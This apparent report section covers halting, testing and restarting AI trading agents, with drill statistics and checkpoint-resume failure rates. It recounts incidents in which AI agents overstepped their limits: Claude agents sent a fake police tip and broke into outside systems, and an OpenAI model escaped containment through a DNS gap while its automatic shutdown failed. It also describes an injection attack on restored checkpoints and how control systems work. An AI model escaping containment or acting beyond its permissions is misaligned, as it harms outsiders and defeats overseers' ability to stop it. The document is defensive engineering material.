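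Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip as one of several kinds of unintended action, some of them on government websites, and says the known cases had "minimal real-world impact". *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal tests. White House officials responded that AI companies must notify anyone affected by such incidents. A halt record should therefore also list the outsiders affected and when they were told. In the police case, Anthropic knew about the tip for the last nine of the 81 days.

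Reading logs late also makes incidents much harder to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth case, from January, was found only in August, when staff were gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious.

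Anthropic had to search so widely because it didn't have a reliable list of the sessions that had reached the internet. A gate can build that list as the agent runs by marking each log entry that records contact with an outside system. It has to base the mark on actual network traffic, since the models in these four cases were online only because of a configuration mistake. Someone can then read the marked entries every day, starting with anything the agent sent to a stranger.

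## Testing the halt and restarting the agent

A halt program does nothing most of the time, so it can break without anyone noticing. Its password may expire, the broker may change a message format, a developer may add a tool that bypasses the gate, or the colleague on the emergency phone list may leave the firm. Unlike faults in the agent, which tend to show up in its daily work, these show up only in a test or an emergency.

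On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Anyone who gets an alert from a system with an automatic stop may assume the stop has worked, so the alarm should continue until the agent has stopped.

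### How often to test

Suppose something breaks the halt λ times a year on average, at random, and a drill every T years finds and repairs the damage. The share of time for which the halt is broken is then:

**1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)**, or roughly **λT / 2** when drills are frequent

The table assumes one such break and one real fault in the agent each year. A drill costs $200, like the false halt in the earlier example, and a halt that fails when needed costs $5,000.

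| Drills | Halt broken when needed | Yearly cost of drills | Expected loss from failed halts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 37% | $200 | $1,840 | $2,040 |
| Quarterly | 12% | $800 | $580 | $1,380 |
| Monthly | 4% | $2,400 | $200 | $2,600 |

Quarterly drills are the cheapest of the three here. If a failed halt would cost $500,000, the best interval between drills drops to about ten days. Some checks, such as logging in to the broker with the halt program's credentials, cost almost nothing, so an owner can run them every morning however much a failed halt would cost.

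### From simulated markets to live drills

A simulated market is the cheapest place to start, and testers can stage events there that nobody would want to cause in a real one. Wang and Saxena showed three models a fake headline, and all three sold their whole position. When 400 agents made the same decision, the simulated market crashed in every run. The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks didn't start in any of the 300 headline runs, but automatic halts and loss limits outside the model prevented the crash. A simulation should therefore test whether the halt triggers, as well as what happens afterwards. The main weakness of simulation is that a simulated broker behaves the way its programmer expects.

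Fault injection deliberately introduces faults into the simulated broker. A program can inject each fault at every step of the halt and run thousands of combinations overnight.

| Injected fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The reply to a cancellation gets lost | The halt program marks the order as unknown and asks for its status |
| A fill report arrives after the confirmed cancellation | It recalculates the position and reconciles again |
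| The gateway to the broker dies after the first cancellation | It tries the second route, then calls a person |
| The halt program crashes halfway | It restarts, reads the gate's log and continues |
| A second halt arrives during the first | The first halt continues undisturbed |

The last test exposes a flaw in the gate pseudocode given earlier, which raises the agent's counter at every halt. Suppose a loss limit triggers a halt and a person presses the button a moment later. The counter goes from 7 to 8 and then to 9. The gate then rejects the halt program's remaining cancellations because they still carry the value 8, so those orders stay in the market. If the agent is already halted, the gate should log the second request and leave the counter and setting unchanged.

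A live drill is the most expensive test, but it reveals problems that simulations leave out, such as a broker's phone line that nobody answers. The owner lets the agent place a few orders for one or two shares each, then triggers the halt without warning the person on duty. The owner should be happy for these orders to be filled, since placing orders while intending to cancel them can count as market manipulation. Some drills should take place at busy times, such as the market's opening, and at least one a year should include cancelling an order by telephone.

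### What to measure

The same measures work for drills and real halts. The right-hand column applies them to the halt record in the worked example.

| Measure | How to count it | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to last side effect | From the halt order to the last outside change, using outside records | 13 milliseconds for orders, up to ten minutes for the payment |
| Orders confirmed cancelled | Share of open orders with a confirmed cancellation | 3 of 3, in about a second |
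| Unknown outcomes | Actions without a final result at a set deadline | 1 after a minute, 0 after about ten |
| Unexplained breaks | Differences that nobody can account for | 0 of 2 |
| Time to complete reconciliation | From the halt order until the account meets all four conditions | About 15 minutes |
| False halts | Halts per month without a real fault | 1, if Y had simply not traded for 12 seconds |

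A high percentage of confirmed cancellations can make a halt look more complete than it was. If 99.9% of 5,000 cancellations are confirmed, five orders are still unaccounted for, and one of them may be large. Making the triggers less sensitive easily reduces false halts, so the owner should also count the planted faults that the triggers miss in drills.

If a halt succeeds in all n independent drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Even thirty drills without a failure are therefore compatible with a halt that fails one time in ten.

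### What trading firms and banks do

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) describes practice at ten firms that trade with their own money. The firms introduced algorithms slowly, starting with small, closely watched pilot trades. Many reviewed an established algorithm as if it were new before using it in another market. Testing was less consistent. Some firms replayed past periods of market stress and added new ones as they happened, while others tried few scenarios or didn't document their procedures. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations.

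The review doesn't mention kill switches, even though the FCA was checking compliance with RTS 6, which requires firms to be able to cancel all orders immediately. The review is good evidence that careful firms introduce algorithms in stages, but it provides no evidence on whether their halts work.

Published designs for AI trading agents often leave out the halt. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs and found none that described a way to stop trading without waiting for the model. Seven of the designs had public code, but none of it enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. None of it could place real orders either, so anyone deploying it would have to write the order-placing code and could add a gate at the same time.

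Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked 230 people who work at banks in which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was "least prepared". Regulatory reporting got 37.83% of the answers and kill-switch protocols got 34.35%. The widely repeated claim that 72% of American banks lack kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures comes from adding these two shares.

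In the survey, 79 of the 230 respondents considered the kill switch their bank's weakest area of the four. We can't infer from this how many banks lack one, because respondents at well-prepared banks still had to pick an area, and someone whose bank had no kill switch could have picked reporting.

Some accounts of the figure changed its meaning. A Wolters Kluwer press release (2026) described the 34.35% as respondents who said that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, went further, and Wang and Saxena repeated the claim. Corporate Compliance Insights reported the question correctly.

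In a survey of 950 executives by the advisory firm Grant Thornton (2026), banks were more likely than any other industry to call their AI controls untested. The finding covers all AI controls, not only halts, and a ranking of industries doesn't show how common untested controls are.

### OpenAI's pause and restart

After the failed shutdown, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in late September. TechSpot reports that the pause covered training, evaluation and the use of those models with tools. Work was to resume after OpenAI had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing, in which testers try to break the safeguards. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes a vaguer condition: "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The first condition is better because someone else could check whether OpenAI had met it.

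During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments of the kind used in aviation.

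OpenAI's frontier training now has no live internet access. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* sorts their findings into escapes from virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks meant to be isolated.

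By November OpenAI also had a central stop for its research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that ends a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works. A monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room, and the next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. The delay comes from a cache in the permission check, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests that depend on it.

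This gate fails closed, and 35 seconds is much faster than two and a half hours. It would still be slow for trading, since an agent that trades every five seconds could make seven more trades in that time, and one trading at Knight's rate could make almost 52,000. The gate covers only the suspension step. A program that the model has already started could keep running without requesting more output from the model, and somebody still has to find out what the job did. As with expiring permissions, one fault in the controller could stop everything that depends on it, which could leave a trading firm with hundreds of half-finished hedges.

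OpenAI's earlier pause shows the risk of relying on tests to decide when to restart. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in some training, during which the company strengthened its research environments and had testers attack them. The DNS escape happened about a month later. The testing before the restart had missed at least one way out, so it makes sense that testing now continues while the models run.

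### Who may restart the agent, and when

For a trading agent, the person releasing the latch should check five things:

1. The account meets all the conditions for reconciliation.
2. Somebody has reproduced the fault in a test and shown that the fix prevents it.
3. The agent's old permissions no longer work, and someone has reviewed its memory and scheduled jobs.
4. The halt has passed a new test, including any part that failed last time.
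5. Limits for the first stage are in force, and a named person is available to watch.

The second check is to turn each accident into a permanent test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example from July. A model built for long tasks failed in ways that the existing tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access to it and built new tests from the failures. If nobody can find the cause of an accident, the owner can keep the agent halted or restart it under limits so tight that the harm from a repeat would be acceptable.

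The agent must not be able to release its own latch. In a firm, two people should agree to release it: one who understands the strategy and one from risk control who doesn't earn anything from it. The firm should name them and their deputies before any halt, because many people will ask for a profitable agent to be restarted. The FCA found that some firms' lists of algorithms didn't specify who was approved to operate them. A private owner has no risk department, but can write the checklist in advance and wait until the next day to use it.

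### Resuming from a checkpoint

As on a factory machine, releasing the latch doesn't start the agent, so somebody still has to choose how to start it. The quickest way is to load the agent's last checkpoint and let it carry on. *Safe to Resume?* tested this with LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B. It ran 347 tasks on each of the five systems (1,735 runs), then restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and looked for five kinds of failure. The trading examples here are illustrative.

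| What can go wrong | Trading example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The plan comes back without the order file | 67% |
| Parts of the checkpoint come from different moments | A note says "hedge complete", but the order list predates the hedge | 28% |
| The outside world has changed | An approval refers to yesterday's price | 11% |
| The agent makes a different choice the second time | It buys a share that nobody approved | 68% |
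| The agent forgets something it did outside | It pays an invoice again | 2% |

Actual harm would be rarer than these rates, because the researchers counted any mismatch that could change the outcome of the task, whether or not it did. But when they tried to exploit 30 findings they had picked, using malicious instructions, all 30 attacks worked. Saving more state helps with some of the failures. E2B saves the whole virtual machine, including its memory, and had none of the first two kinds, but no snapshot includes the state of the broker or the bank.

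The 2% is low mainly because few of the tasks involved payments or messages. In the double-payment example, a user approves an invoice and LangGraph saves a checkpoint. The agent pays, then asks another service for the receipt, and that request fails. The payment step never finishes, so the latest checkpoint still shows an approved, unpaid invoice. After the restart, the agent pays again under the same approval. The researchers had an attacker cause the failed request, but an ordinary network fault, or a halt at that moment, could also lead to a double payment.

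To measure how often a badly timed halt makes an agent repeat or skip an action, researchers built 96 tasks with payments, messages and other lasting changes, and interrupted each one between the action and its record. When the agent acted first and recorded afterwards, 90 of the 96 restarts repeated or skipped an action. Recording first was no better, with 93 failures. A payment needs an idempotency key or a lasting record outside the agent.

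Vague wording also causes problems. The researchers found 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on when someone read them, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. "Sell if X falls 2% below the current price" means something different after a weekend, so the checkpoint should contain the actual price.

The command to resume also needs testing. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a test in which a person approved an action, the agent carried it out, and a second resume command arrived with an edited decision. The software ignored the edit and repeated the action with the old value. A trader who approved a sale of 350 shares and then changed it to 100 could end up selling 700.

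Restoring the agent can also restore the mistake that caused the halt. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs and judged that going back to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The typical fault also arose less than a fifth of the way through the run, so a recent checkpoint would usually contain it. An AI model made these judgements, so the exact counts are uncertain.

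Resuming is reasonable after a short pause if nobody doubts the agent and nothing outside has changed. After a safe halt, a new session that starts from the reconciled account is the better default. OpenAI made a similar choice in September. According to TechSpot, the company will not resume training the model that got out and plans a fresh run instead.

### Handing over an unfinished task

A new session still needs information on what is left to do. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pay an invoice and send the receipt, but passes the task to another model after paying. The second model could pay twice by starting again, or fail to send the receipt by treating the job as finished once it finds the payment.

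The method fixes the list of completed and remaining work before the second model proposes anything, so the model can't drop an item by leaving it out. The model then submits a plan for the remaining work. A program checks that the plan covers the whole list and repeats nothing, and only then lets the model make changes. An item counts as finished when the outside service confirms it.

Deng and colleagues designed this method to save money by letting a cheap model begin a task and a stronger one finish it. Across five test environments, one such pair scored 70.8% at about a third of the cost of using the stronger model alone, which scored 69.6%. The checks on the list matter more for a halt. In an audit, the method identified 62 of the 68 lasting changes that remained to be made. The other six could have gone undone without anyone noticing, because the later steps check the plan only against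 the list.

The method also keeps the first model's accepted choices, with no step for checking whether they were wise. That is sensible in a routine handover, but after a halt those choices may be the problem. A person should write or at least check the list, and the list needs a third category for work the agent should abandon.

In the worked example, a colleague reviews the account at 17:00 UTC and sells 350 X, which leaves $10,000 on each side. The owner still wants the original pair of 1,000 X and 2,500 Y. The new session gets this list:

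| Item | Status | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 200 X held, 500 Y owed | Done | Start from this position |
| Payment of $5,000 | Done | Do not send it again |
| Order C, 500 more X | Abandoned | Do not replace it |
| 800 X to buy, 2,000 Y to sell | Remaining | Keep the two sides balanced |

Balancing the account first also takes the pressure off the restart. With $17,500 of unhedged shares, everyone would want the agent back that afternoon.

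### Restarting in stages

The agent then gets its powers back gradually, much as the firms in the FCA review introduced new algorithms.

| Stage | What the gate allows | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Lookups; the gate logs proposed orders but doesn't send them | After a full trading day in which the agent's figures match the broker's and a person would have approved every order |
| Small limits | One order at a time, up to $500 | After 60 trades without an unexplained break, and one successful halt drill |
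| Full | Normal limits | |

The agent makes no trades in the read-only stage, so that stage is safe but can't test how the agent handles a partial fill. In the second stage, the agent alternates purchases of 10 X with sales of 25 Y. After 60 trades it has bought 300 X and sold 750 Y, and a mistake in any one order would have involved at most $500. By the 3/n rule, 60 clean trades suggest that fewer than about 5% of trades go wrong. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 300 clean trades, and even then the result would apply only to the kind of market the agent traded in.

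Any new halt sends the agent back to read-only. If a firm has halted 1,000 copies, it should take one copy through all the stages before starting the others in groups, because a fault that survived the repair will probably be in every copy.
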